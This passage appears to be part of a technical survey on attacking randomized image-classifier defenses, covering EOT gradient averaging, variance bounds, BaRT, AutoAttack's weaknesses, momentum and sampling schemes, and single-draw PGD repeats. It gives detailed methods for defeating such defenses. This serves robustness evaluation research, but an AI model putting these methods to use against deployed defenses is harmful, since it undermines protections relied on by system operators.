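The method takes k ordinary gradient steps, without the sign function. Let Δ be the gap between f at the starting point and its lowest possible value. With m draws per step the variance becomes V/m, and the best constant step size under their rule is the smaller of 1/L and √(2Δm/(LVk)). The output is one of the k points visited, chosen at random. It satisfies

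$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x_{\text{out}})\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2L\Delta}{k}+2\sqrt{\frac{2L\Delta V}{k\,m}}$$

The first term comes from curvature and depends only on the number of steps. The second comes from noise and depends only on the gradient budget, as in the random walk. For a fixed budget B = km, the two terms are equal at m = √(2VB/(LΔ)). Well below that value, changing m barely affects the guarantee. Above it, more draws per step make the guarantee noticeably worse because the budget allows fewer steps. A noisier gradient or a larger budget raises the threshold.

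The noise term falls only with the square root of the budget, so halving the noise term takes four times as many gradients. The theorem bounds the size of the gradient, and a small gradient means only that the attack has reached a point where the average loss is nearly flat, which may not be where the loss is highest. The bound also applies on average over runs, so a single run can do worse. Ghadimi and Lan therefore suggest running the method several times and using fresh samples to choose the best result.

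PGD violates the third assumption because it projects every step. Ghadimi, Lan and Zhang (2013), in *Mini-batch Stochastic Approximation Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Composite Optimization*, extended the analysis to projected steps. With a constant step size of 1/(2L) and ordinary Euclidean projection, the expected squared size of the projected gradient is at most

$$\frac{8L\Delta}{k}+\frac{6V}{m}$$

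Here, taking more steps does not reduce the noise term. With one draw per step, their bound stays above zero for any step sizes, so they average several samples at each step. For a given budget B, they set m in proportion to √(VB), so an attacker with four times the budget would double both the draws per step and the number of steps. They also suggest adjusting m during the run according to the variance measured at each point.

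The contrast with the unconstrained result doesn't establish that averaging is necessary, because a bound that stops shrinking doesn't prove that single-draw PGD fails. Neither theorem covers PGD's signed steps, and most neural networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, so no finite L exists for a single draw. The theorems are useful mainly for showing how the terms scale, and they can't give the right m for a particular defense.

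### How attack strength changes with more draws

Published results differ on when extra draws stop helping. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* found no significant gain beyond 10 draws and used 10. In *Stochastic Security*, the attack came close to full strength at about 15 to 20 draws. For an attack that transfers between defenses, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a substantial gain from one draw to five but only a marginal one from five to ten.

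The number of samples needed can depend on the perturbation budget, even for the same defense. In *DRIFT*, going from 10 draws to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 1.06 points at a budget of 1/255, but by 6.34 points at 8/255. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found EOT no stronger than ordinary PGD against its defense, and concluded that the single-draw gradients were already reliable. However, averaging across PGD steps could produce the same result even if the individual gradients were noisy.

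A flat curve between 10 and 20 draws is weak evidence that 10 are enough. When μ/σ is 0.1, doubling the draws to 20 lowers the chance of a wrong-way step only from 38% to 33%. An evaluator could easily miss the effect of such a small change, even though 400 draws would lower the chance to 2%. Multiplying the draws by ten or more is a better test. In the *DRIFT* experiment, the evaluators raised m and kept all other settings fixed, so the attack with 20 draws used four times as many gradients as the one with five. The larger attack was stronger, but more steps might have helped just as much.

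### When the attack and the answer use different draws

The attacker computes a perturbation with one set of draws, and the defender classifies the result with another. Däubener and Fischer, in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out when the prediction survives this mismatch. Their defender averages the class scores over several draws and picks the highest. Let h_c(x) be the margin by which the true class beats class c under the defender's draws, and δ the perturbation that the attacker computed. Let θ be the angle between δ and −∇h_c, the direction in which the margin shrinks fastest. Let L limit how fast the margin's gradient can change, and suppose that the original image is classified correctly under both sets of draws. The prediction then stays correct if, for every wrong class c,

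$$\|\delta\|\;<\;r_c=\frac{h_c(x)}{\|\nabla h_c(x)\|\cos\theta+\frac{L}{2}\|\delta\|}$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, r_c counts as infinite. To first order, the perturbation reduces the margin by ‖δ‖·‖∇h_c‖·cos θ, and curvature can reduce it by at most another (L/2)‖δ‖². If the total reduction is smaller than h_c(x), the true class still wins. For a linear classifier, L is 0 and the attack fails if and only if this condition holds.

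So a prediction resists attack if it has a large margin, a short gradient or a large angle. Only the angle is specific to randomized defenses. Däubener and Fischer argue that it grows with the gradient variance and shrinks as the mean gradient gets longer. They did not prove this, but a simulation with pairs of random 1,000-dimensional vectors agreed. A rough approximation shows why. Let μ now be the mean of −∇h_c and V its total variance, with m draws for the attack and n for the prediction. Replacing the inner product and the squared lengths with their expected values gives

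$$\cos\theta\approx\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+V/m}\;\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+V/n}}$$

More draws for the attack make the angle smaller. One might expect more draws for the prediction to help the attacker too, since they also reduce the angle. Däubener and Fischer showed that they do not. The condition depends on ‖∇h_c‖·cos θ, and averaging more test draws shortens ‖∇h_c‖ just as it raises cos θ. In the approximation, ‖∇h_c‖ is about √(‖μ‖² + V/n), so n cancels:

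$$\|\nabla h_c\|\cos\theta\;\approx\;\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{1+V/(m\|\mu\|^2)}}$$

If V/‖μ‖² is 100, a one-step attack achieves about 10% of the largest possible margin reduction with one draw, 41% with 20, 71% with 100 and 89% with 400.

Even with unlimited draws, the angle does not reach zero, because the defender's own draws still vary. For this reason, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes EOT as a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimizes against one version of the defense and is tested against another. But an attacker who can't know the test draws has no better direction than the mean gradient for lowering the expected margin. *DIGN* gives the corresponding comparison for the loss. To first order, one perturbation for all draws can raise the average loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the mean derivatives. An attacker who knew each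 draw could raise it by ε times the sum of the mean absolute derivatives. For the pixel in the first section, these increases are 0.375ε and 1.125ε, and more sampling can't close the gap between them.

Däubener and Fischer tested their account on six networks. Four classified small pictures of clothing: two with random weights and two with Gaussian noise added to the input. The other two classified CIFAR-10 images and randomly dropped activations at test time, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. The main attack took a single gradient step, using 1 to 100 draws and in some cases 1,000. Accuracy fell as the attacker added draws, both under this attack and under 100-step PGD. Däubener and Fischer note, however, that an iterative attack collects new draws at every step and so may need only a few each time.

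Another comparison used pairs of networks with the same architecture but different amounts of randomness, always with 100 draws for the attack. In the pair with random weights, the network with three times the gradient standard deviation kept 48.0% accuracy under attack, and the other kept 36.5%. With input noise, the noisier network kept 39.7% and the other 35.9%. With dropped activations, the figures were 47.0% and 42.8%. In all three pairs, the more robust network also had a slightly shorter mean gradient. These results fit the theory but don't isolate the effect of gradient variance, because the networks also differed in how they were trained.

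Raising the number of test draws from 1 to 100 changed accuracy under attack by less than one percentage point for five of the six networks. For the sixth, the noisier network with random weights, accuracy under attack rose from 44.7% to 48.0%. Its accuracy on clean images also rose, from 79.2% to 85.7%, so the extra draws probably just made its predictions better.

The condition for curved classifiers is a weak guarantee in practice. On a network smoothed with Gaussian noise, L could be capped at 20, and the share of images that met the condition fell toward zero as the perturbations grew, well before the network's real accuracy did. The linear version predicted the real accuracy well for small perturbations. Neither version can certify an image in advance, because both depend on the particular attack and draws.

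### Whether a huge number of transformations defeats sampling

Defenders sometimes argue that their randomness has too many possible settings for any attacker to sample. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2021) made an extreme version of this argument in *The art of defense*. Their defense protects classifiers of point clouds, which are sets of 3D points that describe an object's surface, by shuffling the order of the points before classification. A cloud of n points has n! orderings, and their clouds had 1,024 or 2,048 points. They reasoned that an attacker has a 1/n! chance of sampling the defender's ordering, so the usual 10 to 30 draws cannot recover the true gradient.

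Their experiments seemed to support this. An iterative attack on PointNet, a standard point-cloud classifier, succeeded 98.87% of the time without the defense and 0.49% with it. EOT with 10 to 100 draws succeeded between 0.20% and 0.41% of the time, and the highest numbers of draws did no better than the lowest.

EOT estimates an average gradient, so it doesn't need to guess which transformation the defender will draw. The expected squared error of that estimate is V/m, which doesn't include the number of possible transformations. Similarly, an opinion poll's accuracy depends on the sample size and how much people disagree, and hardly at all on the country's population. Gaussian noise has infinitely many possible values, yet attackers routinely estimate gradients through it. Conversely, a defense with only two transformations can require many samples. If the two are equally likely and a derivative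 is +101 under one and −99 under the other, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 100, so even 10,000 random draws leave a 16% chance of getting the sign wrong. But when there are few transformations, the attacker can compute the gradient under each one instead of sampling, which in this example gives the exact mean from two gradients.

Shuffling is close to the easiest case for an attacker. It doesn't reduce accuracy because the classifier's output is the same for every ordering of the points. The loss and its gradient with respect to the original points are therefore also the same for every ordering, so V is zero and a single draw gives the exact gradient.

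The attacks probably failed because of how Zhang and colleagues defined the gradient. Their formula differentiates with respect to the shuffled cloud, so the derivatives come out in shuffled order. Unless the attacker undoes the shuffle before using them, each point will move according to some other point's derivative. Averaging does not fix this. Suppose three points have derivatives of +5, −1 and −1 along one axis. As the number of random orderings grows, the average for each point approaches +1, so all three move in the same direction and two of them move the wrong way. That would explain why 100 draws worked no better than 10, if the experiments used the gradient as the formula defines it.

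Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that adversarial examples made on the undefended network transfer well to the defended one. An attacker can therefore use a simpler attack that leaves out the shuffling and needs no random draws.

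## Reducing gradient noise: losses, momentum and sampling schemes

Extra draws reduce gradient noise only slowly, so it can take less computation to make the individual gradients agree better or to combine gradients from many steps. In 2022, Sitawarin and colleagues did both in an attack on defenses that randomly transform their input. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, their strongest defense kept 70.8% accuracy under standard EOT but only 6.3% under the new attack.

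### BaRT and its first evaluation

The defense was modeled on the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) built from many individually weak defenses in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. BaRT picks several transformations for each image, such as swirling, zooming, added noise or JPEG compression, and applies them in random order with random strengths. According to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, the team could defeat each of the 25 transformations when it was used alone. But with ten per image, the network kept 36% accuracy on ImageNet under attack, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network. BaRT also lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 76% to 65%.

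The team's attack combined PGD, EOT and BPDA. Because some of the transformations have no useful derivative, the team trained a small neural network to approximate each one and used that network's gradient instead. NVIDIA's article justifies this by arguing that nearly equal functions should have nearly equal gradients, but that does not follow. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 10.

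Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette and compared several ways of computing the gradient. Each attack used EOT with 40 PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the accuracy left after each attack:

| Gradient used for the transformations | Full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation networks (BPDA) for most | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function for all | 36.5% | 41.3% |
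| Exact where available, BPDA elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact for all | – | 26.1% |

The attack worked better when it treated the transformations as if they did nothing than when it used networks to imitate them. One reason is that each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, while cropping a 224-pixel image can move its contents much farther. The networks had also trained on clean images, but in the attack they received images that other transformations had already changed. Since BaRT applies transformations in sequence, a bad gradient for one of them can ruin the gradient for the whole sequence.

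Averaging more draws would not remove these errors, so Sitawarin and colleagues used only differentiable transformations in the rest of their work, replacing operations such as rounding with smooth approximations. They also searched automatically for the settings that were hardest to attack. The resulting Imagenette defense selects 14 of 18 transformation types for each draw, may skip some of them, and averages the predicted probabilities over 20 draws.

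### Measuring how much the gradients disagree

To compare attacks, Sitawarin and colleagues computed a gradient for each of n single draws and kept only the signs. Write s_j for the list of signs in draw j, s̄ for the average of these lists and d for the number of pixel values. They used three measures of spread:

- The variance per pixel value, $\frac{1}{d(n-1)}\sum_j \|s_j-\bar s\|^2$.
- The average cosine similarity between each s_j and s̄, which is 1 if all the draws agree.
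- The percentage of entries in which a draw has the same sign as the average.

They found that the three were highly correlated. For two of them, this follows from the definitions. Every entry of s_j is +1 or −1, so its length is always √d. The average cosine is then ‖s̄‖/√d, and expanding the square in the variance gives

$$\text{variance}=\frac{n}{n-1}\big(1-\text{cosine}^2\big)$$

A variance of 1 means the signs agree no more often than coin tosses. Standard EOT had a variance of 0.97. If the variance were the same at every pixel, the more common sign would appear in only about 59% of draws.

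None of these measures shows whether the gradients are right, since a method that always returned the same wrong direction would have no variance.

### The loss, the backward pass and the optimizer

The new attack maximizes the linear loss, or expected margin, whose gradients had the lowest variance of the three losses tested. The gradients of expected cross-entropy, the standard EOT loss, had the highest.

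The next change concerns how the attack computes gradients inside the network. Many image classifiers are residual networks, made of blocks that add a correction f(h) to their input h. The unchanged copy of h travels along a "skip connection". For a single number, the derivative of h + f(h) is 1 + f′(h). The skip gradient method (SGM) replaces this with

$$1+\gamma f'(h),\qquad 0<\gamma<1$$

SGM leaves the forward pass unchanged but shrinks the gradient each time it passes through a correction. With γ = 0.5, the value used here, a path through four corrections has a sixteenth of its normal weight. The result is no longer the true gradient of the loss, but this bias is meant to make gradients from different draws agree more closely.

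*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) developed SGM for attacks that transfer from one network to another. Sitawarin and colleagues borrowed it because they regarded an attack on a randomized defense as a transfer from some random draws to others. They also tried three other techniques from transfer attacks, including a form of momentum, but these generally weakened the attack.

The last part is the optimizer. Ordinary momentum keeps a running sum v of past gradients and moves the image in that direction:

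$$v_k=\lambda v_{k-1}+g_k=g_k+\lambda g_{k-1}+\lambda^2 g_{k-2}+\dots$$

Here g_k is the gradient at step k and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old gradients fade. Suppose that the true gradient stays constant and every step uses fresh draws with variance σ². The weights add up to 1/(1 − λ) and their squares to 1/(1 − λ²), so after rescaling to a weighted average, the variance is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{1-\lambda^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

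With λ = 0.9, momentum therefore reduces noise as much as averaging the gradients from 19 steps equally, with almost no extra computation. With λ = 0.99, it matches an equal average over 199 steps. But the gradients are then 99 steps old on average, compared with nine for λ = 0.9, and the right direction may have changed since they were computed.

Sitawarin and colleagues found that their results depended heavily on λ and the best value varied between settings. They therefore used aggregated momentum (AggMo), which keeps several running sums with different values of λ and moves by their average. *Aggregated Momentum* (2018) introduced AggMo for training neural networks and found that it stays stable even with large values of λ. In the attack, results were about the same for any number of sums from four upward.

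The attack adds up the signs of the gradients, not the raw gradients, and does not take the sign of the sum, so a pixel moves quickly if its sign is consistent and barely moves if its sign keeps flipping. This works only if each step's sign is right more often than wrong. For the skewed pixel in the first section, whose derivative is +3 in a quarter of draws and −0.5 in the rest, a single draw usually gives the wrong sign, and momentum would reinforce that error. With ten draws per step, the number used in the main experiments, the chance of a wrong sign falls to 24%, and momentum can average out the remaining errors.

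An earlier version of the attack, which Sitawarin and colleagues presented at a workshop, also clipped gradients to remove outliers. Clipping can reduce variance but introduce a serious bias. If the attacker clips the same pixel's derivatives to between −1 and +1, their mean changes from 0.375 to −0.125, and the attack moves the pixel in the wrong direction.

### What each part contributed

The next table shows the Imagenette defense's accuracy under different attacks, all using ten draws per step and no AggMo.

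| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cross-entropy (standard EOT) | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| Loss of mean probability | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Linear loss | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| Linear loss with SGM | 80.1% | 63.8% | 51.7% |

Extra draws helped the attack only with the better losses. In a separate 200-step test, increasing the number of draws from five to 20 reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 62.5% under the linear loss, but accuracy under standard EOT rose from 74.8% to 76.1%. This suggests that standard EOT was hampered both by sampling noise and by the weight its loss gives to draws that are already misclassified.

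Momentum made a larger difference. Without it, the attack with the linear loss and SGM only reduced accuracy to 51%. AggMo without the new loss reduced it to 23%, though much more slowly, and the full attack reduced it to 6.3%. Sitawarin and colleagues scored each attack by classifying the finished images ten times with fresh randomness and averaging the accuracy. The gain was modest on CIFAR-10, where standard EOT left 33.8% accuracy and the new attack left 29.9%.

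The new attack also sampled transformations differently from standard EOT. Standard EOT changed the transformation types and their order for every draw. All the other attacks kept the types and order fixed within a step, varying only the strengths and which transformations to skip. This change alone took EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%, so the gap between standard EOT and the other rows of the table overstates the effect of the loss.

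Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the benefit of a shared order to lower variance, which fell from 0.97 to 0.94. But they measured variance only among draws within the same step. Let W be the average variance among raw gradients that share an order, and B the variance between the mean gradients of different orders. Averaging m draws with independent orders gives a variance of (W + B)/m. With one shared order, the variance is W/m + B, which is larger because averaging no longer reduces B. So lower noise around the true mean gradient can't explain the improvement. The attack may improve because it now takes signs separately for each order, which stops a few orders with very large gradients from dominating the average.

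Even the full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before its accuracy curve started to flatten. At ten draws per step, that is over 10,000 gradients per image. By comparison, Sitawarin and colleagues consider ten PGD steps enough to get close to the best known attack on a deterministic network. In their conference slides, they advise using at least a few thousand steps against random transformations.

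The slow convergence also undermined their attempt to strengthen the defense with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images. They could run only 50 attack steps per training image. On Imagenette, the trained defense kept 8.7% accuracy under the full attack, barely more than the 6.3% without this training, while a deterministic adversarially trained network kept 37.1%. On CIFAR-10, the training raised accuracy from 29.9% to 41.3%, still below the 46.9% of the best deterministic network in their comparison. They attribute the poor results to the weak training attack. The table supports this explanation, since even the linear loss with SGM left 80% accuracy after 50 steps, and an attack that weak mostly produces images the classifier already gets right.

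### Why AutoAttack did worse

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a widely used set of automated attacks. AutoAttack runs two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, followed by FAB and Square. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, and Square alters random square patches without using gradients.

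For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and judged each Square update by its average loss over 20 passes. They left FAB out of this version of AutoAttack because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo the attack. In all nine tests, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the defenses' papers had reported, and Croce and Hein concluded that AutoAttack suits randomized defenses too. But six of the nine tests were on versions of one model, which they attacked without averaging because its randomness mattered so little.

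AutoAttack did badly against the Imagenette defense, which was 89.0% accurate with no attack. Its standard mode, with ten draws per step, lowered accuracy to 85.5%. Its "rand" mode, which runs only the two APGD attacks with 20 draws per step, lowered it to 88.6%.

Sitawarin and colleagues partly blame AutoAttack's rule of stopping on an image after one misclassification. This saves time on a deterministic model, where an image that fools the model once will always fool it. But if a randomized defense misclassifies an image 5% of the time, an attack that checks the image 100 times has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one error. It may then stop and return an image that the defense still classifies correctly 95% of the time.

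AutoAttack had problems besides early stopping. When Sitawarin and colleagues counted every image that the defense misclassified even once during the attack, accuracy was still 77.3% under the standard mode and 83.8% under the rand mode. AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run by default, far fewer than this defense requires. APGD also relies on comparing losses. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, then restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. If noise dominates the measured loss, only about half the steps will seem to raise it, and the restart point may have had the highest measured loss only by chance.

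*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) proposes fixing how AutoAttack selects images by evaluating candidates 20 times and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy. Against purification defenses, this change lowered accuracy by up to ten points and brought the results close to those of 20-step PGD with ten draws per step. *DiffAttack* (2023) likewise argues that an attack on a randomized defense should keep optimizing after the first error.

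AutoAttack sometimes succeeds against random transformations. In *DRIFT*, BaRT kept less than 10% accuracy under AutoAttack on two networks, with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. The difference may come from the choice of transformations or from how the attack computed gradients through them.

More recent studies of AutoAttack provide little evidence about randomized defenses. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) found that EOT usually changed AutoAttack's success rate by 0.1 percentage points or less, but the models tested do not appear to have been random, so EOT would have had nothing to average. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) strengthened APGD by switching losses partway through the attack, but tested it only on deterministic networks.

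### Averaging over nearby images

A gradient can also be unreliable because the loss surface is rugged, so that its slope changes sharply between almost identical images. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, add small Gaussian noise to the current image to create several nearby copies, then average the gradients at those copies. They combined this smoothing with EOT against four defenses that put random noise inside the network. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ten attack steps for two of them, Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) and Weight-Covariance Alignment (WCA):

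| Nearby images × draws per image | PNI | WCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 50.6% | 72.0% |
| 1 × 16 | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| 16 × 1 | 48.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 × 16 | 34.8% | 53.3% |

Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that smoothing and EOT complement each other, but their combined attack used 256 gradients per step, and they did not compare it with EOT using 256 draws at a single image. The attack with 16 nearby images also sampled the defense's randomness 16 times, which may be why it performed about as well as ordinary EOT with 16 draws. Better evidence for smoothing comes from a deterministic defense with a rugged loss surface. This defense had no randomness to average, and smoothing still lowered its accuracy from 63.2% to 43.9%.

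They also tried two momentum-based transfer attacks on the same randomized defenses. One uses Nesterov momentum, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point. On CIFAR-10, it did about as well as ten-step PGD. The other corrects each gradient using samples from around the previous point. It was much stronger against two of the four defenses, reducing accuracy on PNI from 49.4% to 38.3%, but the extra samples add computation to each step.

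Smoothing changes the objective, since the attacker raises the average loss around the image instead of the loss at the image. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) analyzes a similar problem in transfer attacks that use random transformations to improve the gradient. Averaging gradients over m transformations divides the noise terms by m, but any bias that the transformations introduce remains.

### Choosing draws more carefully

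Two standard statistical techniques reduce noise without more draws. No published work appears to test either against a stochastic defense, so the case for them is theoretical.

Antithetic sampling pairs each draw with its opposite. If a defense adds noise t from a symmetric distribution, the attacker computes gradients for both t and −t. Let r be the correlation between a derivative's values in the two draws. The variance of their average is

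$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}(1+r)$$

For two independent draws, r is 0. If the derivative changes linearly with the noise, r is −1 and the pair gives the exact mean. If the derivative depends only on the size of the noise and not its sign, r is 1 and the second draw adds no information. The method suits small added noise or rotations in either direction, but not a choice between blurring and JPEG compression, which has no natural opposite.

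Stratified sampling divides the possible draws into groups and samples each group in proportion to its probability. For the skewed pixel, suppose the attacker knows which quarter of the defense's settings produces the derivative of +3. One draw from that quarter and three from the rest give the exact mean of 0.375. Four independent draws have a 32% chance of missing that quarter entirely, which moves the pixel the wrong way. Stratifying removes the variance between groups, so if the groups are transformation orders, the variance falls from (W + B)/m to W/m. Applying 18 transformation types in random order produces far too many combinations to cover, but the attacker could still make each type appear equally often.

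The attacker must also decide whether to use fresh draws at every step, as Athalye and colleagues did in their 2018 attacks, or reuse a fixed set. Reuse makes the objective deterministic, which helps ordinary optimizers converge, but the perturbation may then work only on those draws. Momentum and extra steps can't correct this, because the sampling error is the same at every step. In the previous section's example with μ/σ = 0.1, an average over 20 draws gives the wrong sign for a third of pixels. Fresh draws change which pixels are affected at each step, so the errors partly cancel, whereas a fixed set would push the same third to the wrong bound if the gradients stay roughly constant. Xie and colleagues' attack on random padding, described in the first section, used a fixed set.

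There is little direct evidence on reusing random draws. The closest experiment, in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), limited the defender's draws instead of the attacker's. A diffusion purification defense kept 67% accuracy under attack with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise each time. Alternating between three fixed patterns made it as robust as fresh noise did.

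Reused draws are more useful for comparing two candidate images than for computing gradients. If the attacker evaluates both images on the same draws, much of the noise affects both losses equally and cancels in the difference. APGD could reuse draws to check whether a step really raised the loss, and take fresh draws for the next gradient and for the final test.

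## Whether averaging was needed to break random input defenses

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao and colleagues ran the same attacks with one draw per gradient (m = 1), a control missing from earlier work, and broke nearly every defense they tested. Averaging did help against one defense, which was based on strong Gaussian noise. Writers on EOT usually assume that a random defense defeats any attacker who computes each gradient from one draw. Athalye and colleagues argued this in 2018, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues called EOT a standard technique for models with random components in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

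### How the defenders had tested cropping and padding

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) proposed a defense that cuts 30 random squares of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224-pixel image, enlarges each one and averages the predictions. They attacked a network without this defense, then cropped the altered images. The network classified 40–60% of them correctly; the maximum possible was 76%. With their two other random transformations, pixel deletion and image quilting, it classified 30–40% correctly. They concluded that randomness was "particularly crucial", because a perturbation has to work on a whole distribution of images. But their attacker knew only the network's weights and not the transformation, so it never tried to find such a perturbation.

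Xie and colleagues tested attacks that accounted for their random resizing and padding, but these attacks used only patterns fixed in advance. Inception-v3 kept 97.4% accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack when the attack used one fixed pattern, and 62.9% when it used 21. In a smaller test with four possible padding positions, accuracy was 70.2% on the fourth position when the attack was fitted to the other three. Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that adversarial examples rarely transfer from one pattern to another.

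The choice of attack may explain part of that result. Carlini and Wagner's method looks for a small perturbation that just crosses the decision boundary, so a slight change to the image can undo it. FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget, and with the same 21 patterns it left the 32.8% mentioned in the first section. Neither team had tried a plain attack that takes many steps, uses the full budget and makes a new random draw at each step.

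### Five attacks repeated with one draw per step

Gao and colleagues took the published attack code for five defenses, set m to 1, and adjusted the number of steps and the step size. The success rate is the share of images on which the attack reaches its goal, excluding images that already met the goal before the attack.

| Defense | Original attack, k × m | Step size | Success | Repeat, k × m | Step size | Success |
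|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo) | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 0.1 | 100% | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie) | 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 | 0.1 | 100% | 200 × 1 = 200 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Activation pruning (Dhillon) | 500 × 10 = 5,000 | 0.1 | 100% | 500 × 1 = 500 | 0.1 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao) | 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 | 0.01 | 100% | 40,000 × 1 = 40,000 | 0.1/255 | 98.4% |
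| Statistical detector (Roth) | 100 × 40 = 4,000 | 0.2/255 | 100% | 4,000 × 1 = 4,000 | 0.1/255 | 96.1% |

Only the first two defenses randomly transform the input. Against cropping, the attacker used one crop per step while the defender still combined 30, and the attack needed a step size 100 times smaller than the original. Gao and colleagues repeated only the cropping attack, so it is still unknown whether one random draw per step is enough against pixel deletion and quilting.

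The attack on padding used 200 draws, which can cover at most 1.6% of the 12,528 patterns. Gao and colleagues explain such results by saying that an iterative attack already averages over its steps. That explanation fits small steps, but the step size here was 0.1, and the budget of 8/255 allows each pixel a range only 0.063 wide. If the steps were signed, as in their definition of PGD, each step moved every pixel to one of its bounds, regardless of earlier steps. Very little noise could cancel that way, so the single-draw gradients were probably good enough without averaging.

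The other three rows need more care:

- The attack on activation pruning used Adam, an optimizer that keeps a running average of past gradients. Setting m to 1 therefore did not remove all explicit averaging. The row also counts for less if the repeat used the same faulty implementation of the defense as the original attack.
- K-winners-take-all is not random at all. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the image changes. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over noisy copies of the image to smooth out the jumps. The figure of 1,000 draws simplifies a schedule that rose from 100 to 1,000 at step 20 and to 20,000 at step 40. Over 100 steps, that comes to more than 1.2 million gradients.
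- Roth and colleagues' defense is a detector, which flags images whose classification is suspiciously stable under added noise. This is the only row with equal gradient budgets, and the attack with averaging did 3.9 points better. Gao and colleagues had not tuned the step size for the repeat.

The table shows that these attacks could succeed without averaging at each step, but not that averaging uses more gradients than necessary, because the original attackers had no reason to limit how many they used. Nobody reports trying 33 steps with 30 draws each against random cropping, which would also use about 1,000 gradients. Athalye and colleagues argue that limiting an attacker to fewer than several thousand steps is not meaningful anyway.

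The repeats change the explanation for why these defenses first appeared to work. Padding survived its first evaluation because the attackers reused the same few patterns, not because they averaged too few draws at each step. According to Athalye and colleagues, activation pruning had been tested only against single-step attacks. An attack with 500 steps, using one draw per step, broke it.

Gao and colleagues stress that their ablation "does not invalidate EOT for stronger adaptive evaluations". They advise evaluators to tune a standard attack first and add EOT if that attack is not strong enough, since the weakest attack that works reveals most about why a defense fails. Tramèr and colleagues likewise recommend adding complexity only when simpler attacks fail.

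### Rotation and noise at a fixed gradient budget

To compare the methods fairly, Gao and colleagues also held the gradient budget constant. Their simplest defense rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. They attacked it on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 50 gradients per image:

| Goal of the attack | 10 steps, 5 draws each | 50 steps, 1 draw each |
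|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 100% | 100% |
| One chosen label | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The example command in the *stochastic preprocessing defenses* code scores this defense by a vote over 20 rotations, so the perturbations had to work at many angles. But with success rates this close to 100%, the test could hardly have revealed a difference between the two attacks. PGD-10 with EOT-10 and PGD-100 with EOT-1 also both reached nearly 100% targeted success against BaRT's noise-injection step, which picks a type and strength of noise at random, so that test has the same limitation.

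Gaussian noise was a harder test. Gao and colleagues used ImageNet networks trained on noisy images and classified each attacked image by a vote over 500 noise draws. Here σ is the standard deviation of the pixel noise. At σ = 0.25, PGD with a single draw per step did well if it ran for enough steps. At σ = 0.5, PGD reached 40.3% targeted success with 100 steps of 10 draws each, but 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. Both attacks used 1,000 gradients per image. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

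The step size might explain some of the 5.5-point advantage. Each result is the best from four step sizes, the smallest being 0.5/255. Single-draw attacks need smaller steps than averaged ones, and Gao and colleagues had used 0.1/255 in two of their five repeats. At that size, 1,000 steps could still move a pixel to its bound if its gradient had the right sign slightly more than half the time. Until someone tries smaller steps, it will be unclear how much of the advantage requires averaging.

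Gao and colleagues conclude that averaging helps only when a defense has "sufficient randomness", but they give no threshold that an attacker could check beforehand. The need for averaging depends on how much single draws agree on the sign of the gradient (see the section on gradient variance). How different the transformed images look is a poor guide to that agreement, since rotating a picture by 60 degrees changes almost every pixel the network sees. Gao and colleagues also note that targeted attacks benefit more from averaging because their objective is stricter.

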